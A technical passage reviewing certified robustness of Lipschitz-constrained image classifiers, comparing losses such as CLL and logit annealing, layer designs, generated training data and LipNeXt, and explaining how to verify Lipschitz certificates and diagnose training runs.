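CLL raised CRA on every network except SLL-XL, and the gain was often greatest at the largest radius. On SLL-XL with CIFAR-10, all nine CLL runs were slightly below the listed AOL baseline in accuracy and in CRA at all three radii. With CIFAR-100, the CRA differences were no larger than the variation between seeds.

The conversion formula suggests that CPL-XL gained so much because its original softmax temperature of 1 was far too high for a K of √2. The CLL settings for this network on CIFAR-10 are equivalent to a temperature of about 0.12. SLL-XL did not have this problem. On CIFAR-100, its K was 1.5 without the loss and 6.0 with it, which implies a temperature of 1/4.

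In CPL-XL and LipConv-20, only the last layer could change K under CLL, so the gains on these networks are evidence for an offset and a low temperature, not for recomputing K at every step. If the last layer of CPL-XL had a fixed norm and equal pairwise constants, an AOL loss with u = 0.71 and t = 0.12 would be the same training objective as CLL on CIFAR-10. This AOL loss would probably produce most of the same gain, but Losch and colleagues did not test it.

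CLL on SLL-XL also used a separate offset and temperature for each pair of classes. CRA on CIFAR-100 barely changed, so this refinement seems to matter little there, even with 100 classes.

Unlike the AOL loss, CLL adjusts to a K that can change throughout the network, and only the three comparisons with GloRo test this feature. In those comparisons, CLL raised CRA at 36/255 by 1.8 to 2.9 points. The 2.9-point gain, on 6C2F, is probably an overestimate because its baseline is the originally published GloRo result. When Losch and colleagues retrained GloRo with their own code, its CRA on 8C2F rose from 22.4% to 23.9%, and its accuracy rose by 4 points. They did not report a retrained 6C2F, but a similar rise in CRA there would reduce the gain from CLL to about 1.4 points.

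Losch and colleagues also trained 8C2F on Tiny-ImageNet with a larger margin and more slack (ε = 1.0 and p = 0.025). It reached an accuracy of 33.5% and CRAs of 25.3%, 19.0% and 13.8%. A network of Sandwich layers, another 1-Lipschitz design, had an accuracy of 33.4% and CRAs of 24.7%, 18.1% and 13.4%, and SLL-XL had an accuracy of 32.1% and CRAs of 23.2%, 16.8% and 12.0%. According to their paper, the Sandwich network and SLL-XL were originally trained with the AOL loss. The architectures differ too much to isolate the effect of the loss, but 8C2F has only 4.3 million parameters, compared with 39 million for the Sandwich network and 1.1 billion for SLL-XL. So a small soft-constrained network could compete with the hard-constrained designs of 2023, given a suitable loss.

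### The effect on K and on tightness

Losch and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to larger Lipschitz constants, which they say let the network fit more complex decision boundaries. The measurements support this only weakly.

Under CLL, the K of the classifier alone is not very informative, because the penalty λ largely determines it. The K of the classifier and loss together equals 1/σ, which the user sets in advance. A higher value therefore allows a steeper function but doesn't show that the trained network is steeper.

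According to the paper, CLL raised the Lipschitz constant K on all datasets, except in networks that already used the AOL loss. But in the paper's table, the constant for 6C2F fell from 15.8 to 11.6 while CRA rose by 2.9 points. GloRo on 8C2F also goes against the explanation, because its constant fell from 12.5 in the published network to 3.9 in the retrained one, while CRA rose from 22.4% to 23.9%.

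The constants for LipConv-20 are also hard to interpret because they may be in different units, which could explain part of the apparent 2.6-fold increase from 5.6 to 14.7 with CLL. A 1-Lipschitz network with last-layer rows of length 1 cannot have a pairwise constant above 2, and a temperature of 1 does not change that. The listed 5.6 must therefore include a rescaling of the input pixels, which Losch and colleagues say affects these figures. The 14.7 is exactly 1/σ for the chosen settings, and the paper does not make clear whether it uses the same pixel scale.

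CLL raised tightness by 8 to 11 points in the soft-constrained networks, but its effect in the hard-constrained networks ranged from a 1-point drop to a 5-point gain. Losch and colleagues explain that with a softmax of fixed width, larger score differences soon stop lowering the loss, so training can tighten the bound mainly by shrinking K. With CLL, larger score differences relative to the upper bound continue to lower the loss.

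A steeper loss doesn't seem to be the cause, though. Of the two CLL versions of 8C2F, the one where K with the loss was 10.6 had a tightness of 64%, and the one where it was 4.4 had a tightness of 73% and twice the target radius. A larger target radius penalizes a loose bound more, so it is a likelier reason for the tighter bound.

Tighter bounds probably account for some of the CRA gain over GloRo. If the steepest slope found in the network stayed the same relative to its margins, raising tightness from 71% to 80% would enlarge every certified radius on 4C3F by 13%, and raising it from 53% to 64% would enlarge those on 8C2F by 21%. Larger certified radii obtained this way are useful to anyone who needs certificates, but they do not mean that the network withstands larger disturbances. Accuracy under attack would help to separate the effect of tighter bounds from that of greater robustness,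 but the paper does not report it.

On CIFAR-100, CLL raised CPL-XL's CRA at 108/255 from 12.6% to 21.5%. Tightness rose from 74% to 79%, which would enlarge the radii by only about 7%. That is too little to explain the gain, so CLL must also have widened the margins relative to the network's actual slope.

### How far to trust the comparison

Losch and colleagues adjusted ε and p so that CLL would match or exceed each baseline's accuracy on unaltered images. Matching accuracy makes sense, because a loss can easily raise CRA by giving up accuracy. But it also means that CLL was tuned for the comparison, whereas many of the baselines are published results with their developers' settings.

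Losch and colleagues did tune one baseline on Tiny-ImageNet, where nobody had yet evaluated LipConv networks. They tried four strengths of certificate regularization on the 10-layer version, and CRA at 36/255 stayed between 21.1% and 21.5%. The regularization strength was therefore not the problem, but another part of the training recipe may have been. In 2025, Lai and colleagues trained a 10-layer LipConvNet with plain cross-entropy on the same dataset and reached an accuracy of 38.0% and a CRA of 26.3% at 36/255, higher than even the 25.0% that Losch and colleagues got from their 10-layer network with CLL. Lai and colleagues used block-reflector layers, but in their own tests with logit annealing these beat SOC layers by only 1.6 points. A weak baseline may therefore explain much of the largest gain at 36/255 in the comparison, the 5 points for LipConv-20 on Tiny-ImageNet.

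When Losch and colleagues trained the hard-constrained networks with CLL, they also left the final layer unconstrained instead of normalizing its rows. They say this gave a slight edge but don't report its size. Where CLL gained only a few tenths of a point, this edge could account for the whole difference.

The SLL-XL baseline is uncertain too. On CIFAR-10, Losch and colleagues list CRAs of 65.8%, 58.4% and 51.3% for it, while Lai and colleagues list 64.8%, 55.7% and 47.1%, with the same accuracy of 73.3%. Against the lower figures, CLL would be ahead by 0.7, 2.1 and 3.9 points. The CIFAR-100 figures also differ, with Lai and colleagues listing an accuracy of 47.8% and CRAs of 36.7%, 28.3% and 22.2%. Neither paper explains the difference. Lai and colleagues took their figures from the literature, and Losch and colleagues do not mark theirs as a reproduction, so two versions of the SLL results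 were probably in circulation. The finding that CLL adds nothing on SLL-XL agrees with the algebra, but the measurements support it only if the higher baseline is correct.

All these tests come from one research group, and no later paper appears to compare CLL directly with the AOL loss or with logit annealing. In an October 2023 paper, Fazlyab and colleagues compared their method with GloRo, AOL and SLL networks but not with CLL. Lai and colleagues tested logit annealing against cross-entropy and certificate regularization. The 2026 tutorial by Brau and colleagues discusses Lipschitz-margin training, the AOL loss, GloRo, EMMA and logit annealing but does not mention CLL.

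The nearest thing to a comparison of CLL with logit annealing comes from two separate papers that both report training 10-layer LipConv networks with SOC layers on Tiny-ImageNet.

| Loss | Accuracy | CRA 36/255 | CRA 72/255 | CRA 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLL | 32.4% | 25.0% | 18.4% | 13.3% |
| Logit annealing | 38.0% | 26.5% | 17.7% | 11.3% |

Logit annealing gives higher accuracy and does better at the smallest radius, while CLL does better at the two larger radii. Some of the difference must come from the training recipes, since the block-reflector network also reached 38.0% accuracy when trained with plain cross-entropy. The figures do not show which loss would do better under the same recipe.

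## What the loss adds beside architecture and training data

New certified networks often combine a new loss, a new layer, more parameters and more training images, so the published CRA reflects all of these changes. Lai and colleagues report enough intermediate results to separate their effects. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the loss accounts for more than half of their gain in CRA. On CIFAR-10, the loss contributes much less than the extra training images.

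### The ImageNet ablation

Lai and colleagues started from LiResNet, a residual network with soft-constrained convolutions that Hu and colleagues introduced in 2023 together with the EMMA loss. They first added logit annealing, then replaced a learned downsampling layer with one that outputs the l2 norm of each patch, and finally replaced the later convolutions with block-reflector layers, which gives BRONet.

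| Network | Accuracy | CRA 36/255 | CRA 72/255 | CRA 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 47.3% | 35.3% | 25.1% | 16.9% |
| With logit annealing | 47.8% | 36.6% | 26.7% | 18.7% |
| With norm pooling as well | 48.8% | 37.1% | 26.8% | 18.8% |
| With block-reflector layers as well | 49.3% | 37.6% | 27.9% | 19.6% |

The order of the steps could affect how much each seems to contribute. Lai and colleagues also trained the final architecture without the annealing loss, and it reached an accuracy of 48.8% and CRAs of 36.4%, 25.8% and 17.5%. The loss adds 1.3, 1.6 and 1.8 points of CRA when introduced first, and 1.2, 2.1 and 2.1 points when introduced last. The total gains are 2.3, 2.8 and 2.7 points, so the loss contributes more than half at every radius in either order, but only a quarter of the 2-point gain in accuracy.

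The annealing factor may not be responsible for all of the gain. Logit annealing also adds an offset and temperature to EMMA's shifts. EMMA's target on ImageNet was 72/255, below the largest test radius, so some of the gain at 108/255 may come from requiring a larger margin. A run with a higher EMMA target and no annealing would test this.

### Smaller datasets and other baselines

The next table shows by how many percentage points the results changed when Lai and colleagues added logit annealing to a given network. BRONet-M has 37 million parameters and BRONet-L has 68 million.

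| Dataset | Network | Generated images | Accuracy | CRA 36/255 | CRA 72/255 | CRA 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet-M | no | +0.7 | +0.8 | −0.7 | −2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet-L | no | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LiResNet | yes | −0.3 | 0.0 | +0.9 | +1.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet-M | no | +0.8 | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet-L | no | +0.7 | 0.0 | +0.5 | +1.1 |
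| CIFAR-100 | LiResNet | yes | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +1.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | no | +0.7 | +2.1 | +1.9 | +2.0 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | no | +0.5 | +1.2 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| ImageNet | LiResNet | yes | +0.1 | +1.0 | +1.6 | +1.7 |

On CIFAR-10, annealing raised BRONet-M's CRA from 68.9% to 69.7% at the smallest radius and lowered it from 42.7% to 40.7% at the largest. The annealing factor weakens the gradient on images with large margins, so a drop at the largest radius is unsurprising. With generated training images, annealing instead raised CRA at 108/255. This may be because a network with far more images to fit gives fewer of them margins large enough for annealing to matter.

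Lai and colleagues conclude that the loss helps more on larger and harder datasets, but the evidence is mixed. The gains on CIFAR-100 are small, and those on Tiny-ImageNet may be partly due to a weak baseline. In their runs, LiResNet reached a CRA of 26.2% on Tiny-ImageNet at 36/255, whereas Hu and colleagues reported 30.0% for a LiResNet with EMMA in 2023. BRONet with annealing reached 29.0%.

How much annealing helps also depends on the loss it replaces. Lai and colleagues trained the same 10-layer LipConvNet, built from block-reflector layers, on CIFAR-100 with each of three losses.

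| Loss | Accuracy | CRA 36/255 | CRA 72/255 | CRA 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 48.5% | 34.1% | 22.6% | 14.4% |
| Cross-entropy with certificate regularization | 48.4% | 34.7% | 23.6% | 15.4% |
| Logit annealing | 48.6% | 35.4% | 24.5% | 16.1% |

Certificate regularization already provides about half of the improvement over plain cross-entropy. In 16 comparisons covering three kinds of orthogonal layer, three widths and two datasets, annealing beat certificate regularization by an average of 0.6 points at 36/255 and 0.3 points at 108/255. On CIFAR-10, annealing gained 3.4 points over plain cross-entropy at 108/255. The smaller gains over certificate regularization make BRONet-M's 2-point fall at 108/255 less surprising, since EMMA was already widening that network's margins.

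### Changing the layer with the loss fixed

Lai and colleagues also kept logit annealing and the generated images fixed and changed only the convolutional layers of a LiResNet. Among the layers they compared, LOT makes a matrix orthogonal by multiplying it by an inverse square root, and the Cholesky layer performs Gram–Schmidt orthogonalization using a faster matrix factorization.

| Layer | Backbone layers | CIFAR-10, 36/255 | CIFAR-10, 108/255 | CIFAR-100, 36/255 | CIFAR-100, 108/255 |
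|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | 2 | 76.4% | 52.2% | 47.6% | 26.3% |
| Cayley | 6 | 77.7% | 54.3% | 48.7% | 27.5% |
| Cholesky | 6 | 76.6% | 53.3% | 47.4% | 26.9% |
| SLL | 12 | 76.8% | 53.3% | 47.6% | 27.0% |
| SOC | 12 | 78.2% | 54.1% | 48.9% | 27.8% |
| Norm-regularized convolution | 12 | 78.1% | 54.2% | 48.9% | 27.6% |
| Block reflector | 12 | 78.3% | 54.5% | 49.1% | 27.2% |

At 36/255, the norm-regularized network, whose convolutions are not orthogonal by construction, is within 0.2 points of the best network on both datasets. At 108/255 on CIFAR-100, it beats the block-reflector network. The best and worst networks differ by less than 2 points at 36/255, and some of that difference comes from depth, because LOT, Cayley and Cholesky layers needed so much memory that Lai and colleagues used fewer of them.

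Dense layers show somewhat larger differences. In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) added eight dense layers to the end of a LiResNet and compared ways to bound their norms. On CIFAR-10 at 36/255, CRA ranged from 75.4% for AOL layers to 78.1% for layers based on the matrix exponential or Cholesky factorization. Soft-constrained dense layers reached 77.0%. On CIFAR-100 they came last, at 48.2% against 50.1% for the best. They also learned slowly, overtaking two of the constrained designs only after roughly 300 to 600 epochs.

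Comparing layers after a fixed number of passes over the training data favors slow layers, since a faster layer could train for longer in the same time. In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) therefore gave each of seven convolutional layers the same training time of 2, 10 or 24 hours on one graphics processor. The layers were AOL, Cayley, CPL, LOT, SLL, SOC and BCOP, which assembles a kernel from several orthogonal matrices. All the networks had the same overall architecture, optimizer and AOL loss. The experiments covered four datasets and four network sizes, from 1.5 to 100 million parameters. For each combination, they tried 16 random choices of learning rate and weight decay and kept the one with the best CRA at 36/255 on held-out images.

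These layers need widely different amounts of computation. SOC, for instance, applies five terms of its series in training and twelve at prediction time. Yet Prach and Lampert say that very different methods reach quite similar robust accuracy. Brau and colleagues add that the residual connections inside CPL and SLL improved performance. Because the offset targeted only 36/255, the study provides less evidence about which layer is best at large radii.

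### Generated training images

On the CIFAR datasets, extra training images have a much larger effect than the layer or the form of the loss. The images come from diffusion models, which learn to produce new pictures in the style of a dataset. Hu and colleagues kept the network and the loss fixed and tested several ways of using these images. The table gives CRA at 36/255. "Filtered" means they discarded the fifth of the images whose labels received the lowest confidence from a separate classifier.

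| Training images | Real to generated | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 1:0 | 69.2% | 39.0% |
| Older generator, unfiltered | 1:1 | 75.6% | 46.5% |
| Older generator, filtered | 1:1 | 75.9% | 47.6% |
| Newer generator, unfiltered | 1:1 | 76.1% | 47.3% |
| Newer generator, filtered | 1:1 | 76.5% | 48.5% |
| Newer generator, filtered | 1:2 | 77.1% | 49.2% |
| Newer generator, filtered | 1:3 | 78.1% | 50.1% |
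| Newer generator, filtered | 0:1 | 75.4% | 47.6% |

The best mixture of real and generated images adds 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.1 on CIFAR-100. Training on generated images alone also beats training on real ones alone. The classifier that filtered the generated images was trained on 940 million other photographs, so the filtered results depend on more than the CIFAR images. But filtering adds at most 1.2 points.

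For comparison, the same paper's architectural changes added 5.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.0 on CIFAR-100. Most of this came from the dense layers, which added 3.4 and 2.1 points before any orthogonalization.

Generated images also help older designs. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports gains for all four certified methods it tested. A LOT network reached a CRA of 69.05% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, and a GloRo network's CRA on CIFAR-100 rose from 36.4% to 38.9%.

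Generated images help less on ImageNet, which has far more real images, than on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, adding two million generated images to the training data for BRONet with annealing raised CRA by 3.1 points at 36/255 and by 2.0 points at 108/255. The 2.0-point gain is about as large as the gain from the loss at that radius. On CIFAR-10, generated images raised BRONet-L's CRA at 108/255 by 12 points, from 42.5% to 54.5%, although the training settings also changed slightly.

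### How CRA grows with the training set

Prach and Lampert measured the effect of real data by training on subsets of CIFAR-10. They made the number of passes inversely proportional to the number of images, which kept computation constant. Each doubling of the data raised CRA at 36/255 by about 5 points. At that rate, about 12% more training data would match the 0.8 points that annealing added to BRONet-M.

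Results on MNIST and CIFAR-100 suggest that CRA follows an S-shaped curve as training data increases. It stays near chance with very little data, rises steadily with each doubling, and levels off as it approaches 100%. More computation on the same data helped much less. After long training, a fully connected network did about as well as a convolutional one, which is not true of ordinary image classifiers.

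The rate of 5 points per doubling does not fully hold for generated images. Adding a million of them to the 50,000 real ones is more than four doublings, which at that rate would raise CRA by over 20 points, but Hu and colleagues gained less than 10. Prach and Lampert also found that the benefit of adding generated images eventually diminished for 1-Lipschitz networks of a fixed size. They suggest using larger networks and note that the lower quality of generated images may also contribute.

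They attribute the need for data to the kind of pattern a robust classifier can use. When they removed the 512 directions of greatest variation from the CIFAR-10 images, only 2% of the variance remained. An ordinary network still classified 85% of the test images correctly, but a 1-Lipschitz network had a CRA of 9%, even on the training set. The remaining patterns are informative but so faint that a small disturbance can erase them. A robust network has to rely on stronger patterns, which are harder to generalize from.

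Hu and colleagues offer another explanation for the benefit of generated images. They argue that Lipschitz networks underfit, and that generated images help because they are easier to classify, which leaves more capacity for learning a robust boundary. They found that training accuracy rose faster on generated images. However, the later LipNeXt experiments suggest that large networks, at least, overfit. As the networks grew without extra data, their accuracy improved but their CRA eventually fell.

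### LipNeXt

LipNeXt, a 2026 design that replaces convolutions with shifts and orthogonal matrices, uses the EMMA loss. Hu and colleagues report these results on the three smaller datasets.

| Dataset | Parameters | Generated images | Accuracy | CRA 36/255 | CRA 72/255 | CRA 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
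| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64 million | no | 53.3% | 41.3% | 30.5% | 21.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | no | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | yes | 62.1% | 51.2% | 38.5% | 27.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | yes | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 64 million | no | 42.5% | 32.0% | 21.8% | 15.2% |
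| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | no | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

The smallest LipNeXt is close in size to BRONet-L. Its CRA on CIFAR-10 is 1.0, 2.1 and 2.9 points higher at the three radii than that of BRONet-L without annealing. This gain is larger than annealing gave BRONet-L at any of the three radii. The architecture and its optimizer probably account for most of the difference, though the training settings may not match exactly.

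The table's 55.2% CRA at 36/255 for the largest CIFAR-100 network may be too high. That network's CRA falls by only about 8 points between radius 0 and 36/255, then by 16 points between 36/255 and 72/255. None of the other CIFAR-100 networks shows such a pattern.

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for radii of 36/255 and 1, setting EMMA's maximum training radius to 1.5 times the test radius. None of these networks was trained on generated images.

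| Parameters | Radius | Accuracy | CRA at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| 1 billion | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The earlier LiResNet had a CRA of 14.2% at radius 1, but it had only 51 million parameters. At radius 36/255, the two-billion-parameter network's CRA is 3.6 points higher than BRONet's, or 0.5 points higher if BRONet is trained with generated images.

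The settings of a loss can also have a large effect. Training the larger network for radius 1 instead of 36/255 lowers its accuracy by 16 points. No comparison between logit annealing and another loss shows a difference that large, so the target radius deserves more attention than the choice between EMMA and logit annealing.

In a scaling test on 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, width helped more than depth. Widening a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised CRA from 22.9% to 30.0%. Deepening a 2,048-channel network from 32 to 128 layers raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

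The LipNeXt paper does not ablate the loss. In its other ablations, on CIFAR-10 at 36/255, removing the spatial shifts lowers CRA from 73.2% to 53.6%, while changing the activation function or the padding lowers it by about a point or less. Whether LipNeXt would do better with logit annealing, CLL or the AOL loss is an open question.

### The best certified accuracy so far

The next table lists the highest published CRAs known as of December 2026 for deterministic Lipschitz certificates. The 2026 tutorial by Brau and colleagues describes no design newer than LipNeXt.

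| Dataset | Radius | Original images only | With generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 73.2% (LipNeXt) | 81.7% (LipNeXt) |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 | 59.2% (LipNeXt) | 68.6% (LipNeXt) |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 51.3% (SLL) or 49.0% (AOL) | 55.8% (LipNeXt) |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 44.1% (LipNeXt) | 55.2% (LipNeXt) |
| CIFAR-100 | 72/255 | 31.9% (LipNeXt) | 39.2% (LipNeXt) |
| CIFAR-100 | 108/255 | 23.4% (SLL with CLL) | 29.0% (LiResNet) |
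| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 35.0% (LipNeXt) | 37.0% (LiResNet) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 72/255 | 25.9% (LipNeXt) | 26.8% (LiResNet) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 108/255 | 18.0% (LipNeXt) | 18.6% (LiResNet) |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 41.2% (LipNeXt) | 40.7% (BRONet) |
| ImageNet | 72/255 | 27.9% (BRONet) | 30.3% (BRONet) |
| ImageNet | 108/255 | at least 22.4% (LipNeXt) | 21.6% (BRONet) |
| ImageNet | 1 | 22.4% (LipNeXt) | – |

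The CIFAR-10 record at radius 108/255 without generated images depends on which published figures for SLL are right. If the lower figures are right, the AOL network has the record. The ImageNet entry at radius 108/255 follows from the result at radius 1, because a prediction certified at radius 1 is also certified at every smaller radius.

The networks with the AOL loss or CLL hold records only at 108/255 on the two CIFAR datasets, and only among networks trained without generated images. They are trained for large margins, which lowers their accuracy. The SLL network, for example, classifies 73.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 85.0% for the larger LipNeXt trained without generated images.

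## Checking the certificate and diagnosing a training run

A certificate holds only if its L is at least as large as the network's true Lipschitz constant. Training does not enforce this, so L needs to be checked separately. An understated L is easy to mistake for success because it raises CRA without lowering accuracy.

### A working procedure

1. Fix the norm and the test radius ε in the units of the original pixels. The usual 36/255 equals a change of one brightness level in 1,296 values. That is 42% of the values in a CIFAR image but only 0.7% of those in a 256×256 photograph, where a larger radius makes more sense.
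2. Choose the layer type by image size and training time. In the technical appendix of *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach and colleagues report that SOC had the highest CRA on CIFAR-10 after 24 hours of training, at 66.3%. On 256×256 photographs from ten ImageNet classes, SOC reached only 78.4% and CPL 82.4%, partly because SOC's overhead grows with the image.
3. Choose a loss that fits the layers. An offset and a temperature are enough if L is fixed, but if K can change, the loss has to contain K.
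4. Start with a target radius of about twice ε. Then tune the target, the temperature or slack, and the learning rate by CRA at ε on validation images.
5. Freeze the weights and compute an upper bound on the norm of every layer, including the last one and any preprocessing. Subtracting the mean colour leaves distances unchanged, but dividing pixels by a standard deviation of 0.25 multiplies L by four.
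6. Attack the validation images that the network certifies. A single success within the certified radius proves that something is wrong.
7. Certify the test set once and report the result.

### Bounding the norm from below and from above

Power iteration estimates the norm of W as the length of Wv for some vector v of length 1. The norm is the largest such length, so the estimate is never too high and is usually a little too low, which makes the certified radius too large. If the true norm of each layer is 1 and the estimate is 0.98, the product of the estimates over 20 layers is 0.67, and every radius comes out 50% too large. Running more iterations normally fixes this, but the estimate may never reach the norm if the starting vector happens to be perpendicular to the direction that W stretches most.

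Gram iteration avoids the problem by working on the whole matrix. It starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. Each step replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares all the singular values, so the largest soon far exceeds the rest. After n steps, the bound is the 2ⁿ-th root of the final matrix's Frobenius norm. For singular values of 2 and 1, the successive bounds are 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001. Power iteration on the same matrix gave 1.58, 1.96 and 1.997.

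Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, proved that the bound is valid at every step. In their test, Gram iteration reached the limit of numerical precision in fewer than 12 steps, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000. But each step takes more computation because it multiplies two matrices instead of a matrix and a vector. The matrix entries also grow so fast that the program has to rescale them at each step and undo the rescaling at the end.

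Gram iteration converges slowest on orthogonal layers because all their singular values are equal. For a 128×128 orthogonal matrix, the bound on the spectral norm starts at 11.3 and is still 1.08 after five steps. Over 20 layers, that would make the certified radii 4.5 times too small. After 12 steps the bound is 1.0006, which reduces the radii by about 1% over 20 layers. For such a layer, computing the Frobenius norm of WᵀW − I is a quicker check. If that norm is δ, the spectral norm of W is at most √(1 + δ).

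For convolutions, Delattre and colleagues apply Gram iteration to one small matrix per frequency, which assumes circular padding. The resulting bound may be lower than the true norm of a layer with zero padding. For example, on a signal of two entries, the kernel (1, 0, −1) has norm 0 with circular padding, because both neighbours are the same entry, but norm 1 with zero padding. Computing the circular bound on a grid enlarged by the kernel width minus one gives a valid bound for zero padding.

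### Layers that turned out not to be 1-Lipschitz

A proof that a layer has norm 1 applies to the formula, but the code may compute something slightly different. SOC, for example, cuts off an infinite series. If it stops after the fifth power, a rotation by 1.5 radians also stretches its input by 0.4%, which could compound to 9% over 20 layers.

LOT computes an inverse square root with Newton's method. Lai and colleagues found that this method can fail on ill-conditioned parameters, even in 64-bit arithmetic. When they initialized the parameters with Kaiming initialization, a common random scheme, instead of the identity, the resulting layer was not orthogonal.

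Prach and colleagues left a third design, ECO (explicitly constructed orthogonal convolution), out of their comparison because the released code did not produce 1-Lipschitz layers in their architecture. They noticed this with a check that needs only one forward pass. It computes the variance of each layer's outputs over a batch, meaning their mean squared distance from their average. A 1-Lipschitz layer cannot increase the variance. Each output is at least as close to the layer's output for the average input as the corresponding input is to the average input, and the outputs' mean squared distance is smallest when measured from their own average. In the ECO network the variance rose, and power iteration confirmed that the layers' Lipschitz constants were not 1.

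Checking the variance of a batch can expose a faulty layer but cannot rule out a fault. A layer that doubles distances in one direction and shrinks them in all others may well reduce the variance. Similarly, a power iteration estimate above 1 proves that a layer is faulty, but an estimate of 1 does not prove that it is sound.

### Flaws in GloRo's reference certifier

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three flaws in the code that Leino and colleagues released with GloRo.

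The first is in power iteration. To avoid dividing by zero, the code adds 10⁻⁹ to the vector's length before rescaling it. For a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, the length is 10⁻¹⁰, so the rescaled vector is far too short and the code underestimates the norm by about 6%. The error grows as the weights shrink. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. This left the network's predictions and true Lipschitz constant unchanged, but the certifier reported a CRA of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, all of them certified, so the true CRA was at most about 13%.

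The second flaw is in how the code handles ties. When computing the "not certified" score, the code should leave out only the winning class, but it leaves out every class whose score equals the highest. If all the scores are equal, no other class remains and the code certifies the input at any radius, even though the input lies exactly on the decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such an input by gradient descent, and Tobler and colleagues found some for networks on three datasets.

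The third is a rounding problem. When the weights are near the smallest normal 32-bit floating-point number, the code computes a Lipschitz constant of 0 and certifies everything.

Their replacement is a certifier written in Dafny, a programming language with an automatic proof checker. It uses Gram iteration, rounds square roots upward, and calculates with exact fractions. It truncates long fractions and adds a bound on the resulting error. The table compares the certifier's results with those of the GloRo code on the same networks, which Tobler and colleagues trained with the GloRo method.

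| Dataset | Radius | Accuracy | CRA, verified certifier | CRA, GloRo code | Time to compute the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.40% | 95.41% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.54% | 79.57% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 35.95% | 36.17% | 19 hours |

The differences are tiny, so the flaws seem to matter mainly when someone else supplies the model or the inputs. Once the bounds are computed, certifying an output takes about 8 milliseconds. The verified certifier handles only dense ReLU networks without biases, which explains the low accuracy on CIFAR-10, and it could not check any of the networks that hold the current records.

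### Low-precision arithmetic

Even the verified certifier assumes that the network itself computes with exact real numbers. In practice, networks round, and shorter number formats produce larger errors. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in training, can represent only multiples of 1/64 between 2 and 4. Rounding two scores in that range can shift the margin by up to 0.016, which is 8% of the 0.20 margin that a 1-Lipschitz network needs at radius 36/255. Rounding inside the network adds further error.

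Rounded weights are no longer exactly orthogonal. If rounding raised the norm of each layer by 0.3%, the Lipschitz bound for a 32-layer network would rise by about 10%.

Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt in bfloat16 but kept LiResNet in 32-bit arithmetic because its norm estimates occasionally overflowed in bfloat16. Brau and colleagues point out that LipNeXt's constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole training pipeline, not just that of the certification step. A network trained in low precision can still have a sound certificate if its final weights are checked separately. For LipNeXt, this check takes the weights immediately after a reset to the nearest orthogonal matrix, bounds their norms in 64-bit arithmetic, and runs the certified forward pass in at least 32 bits.

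### What an attack can reveal

A CRA higher than the accuracy under attack means that some certificates are false, provided both figures use the same images, norm, radius and pixel scale. A mismatch in pixel scale is the first thing to rule out.

Comparing certified accuracy with accuracy under attack is a weak test, because images that are robust but uncertified can offset false certificates on others. It is better to attack each certified image within its own certified radius and check whether the prediction changes.

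An attack can find false certificates, but not true ones that lack a valid proof. Suppose the product bound is 1.4 times the true constant, and a bug understates the bound by 20%. The stated L is then still 1.12 times the true constant, so every certificate is true and no attack can succeed. The norms still need to be checked, because the next network trained with the same code may have a tighter bound, and the same bug could then produce false certificates.

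When the bound is sound, a better certifier could gain at most the gap between the share of predictions certified and the share that attacks fail to change. On the MNIST network of Tobler and colleagues, the verified certifier covered 95.74% of all predictions and the attacks failed to change 97.46%, a gap of 1.72 points.

### Reading the symptoms

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
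| Good accuracy, CRA near zero | Margins too small relative to L | Raise the offset or target radius; with fixed L, also raise the temperature |
| Accuracy and CRA both low | Target radius too large, vanishing gradients or too little training | Lower the target, inspect gradients layer by layer, train longer |
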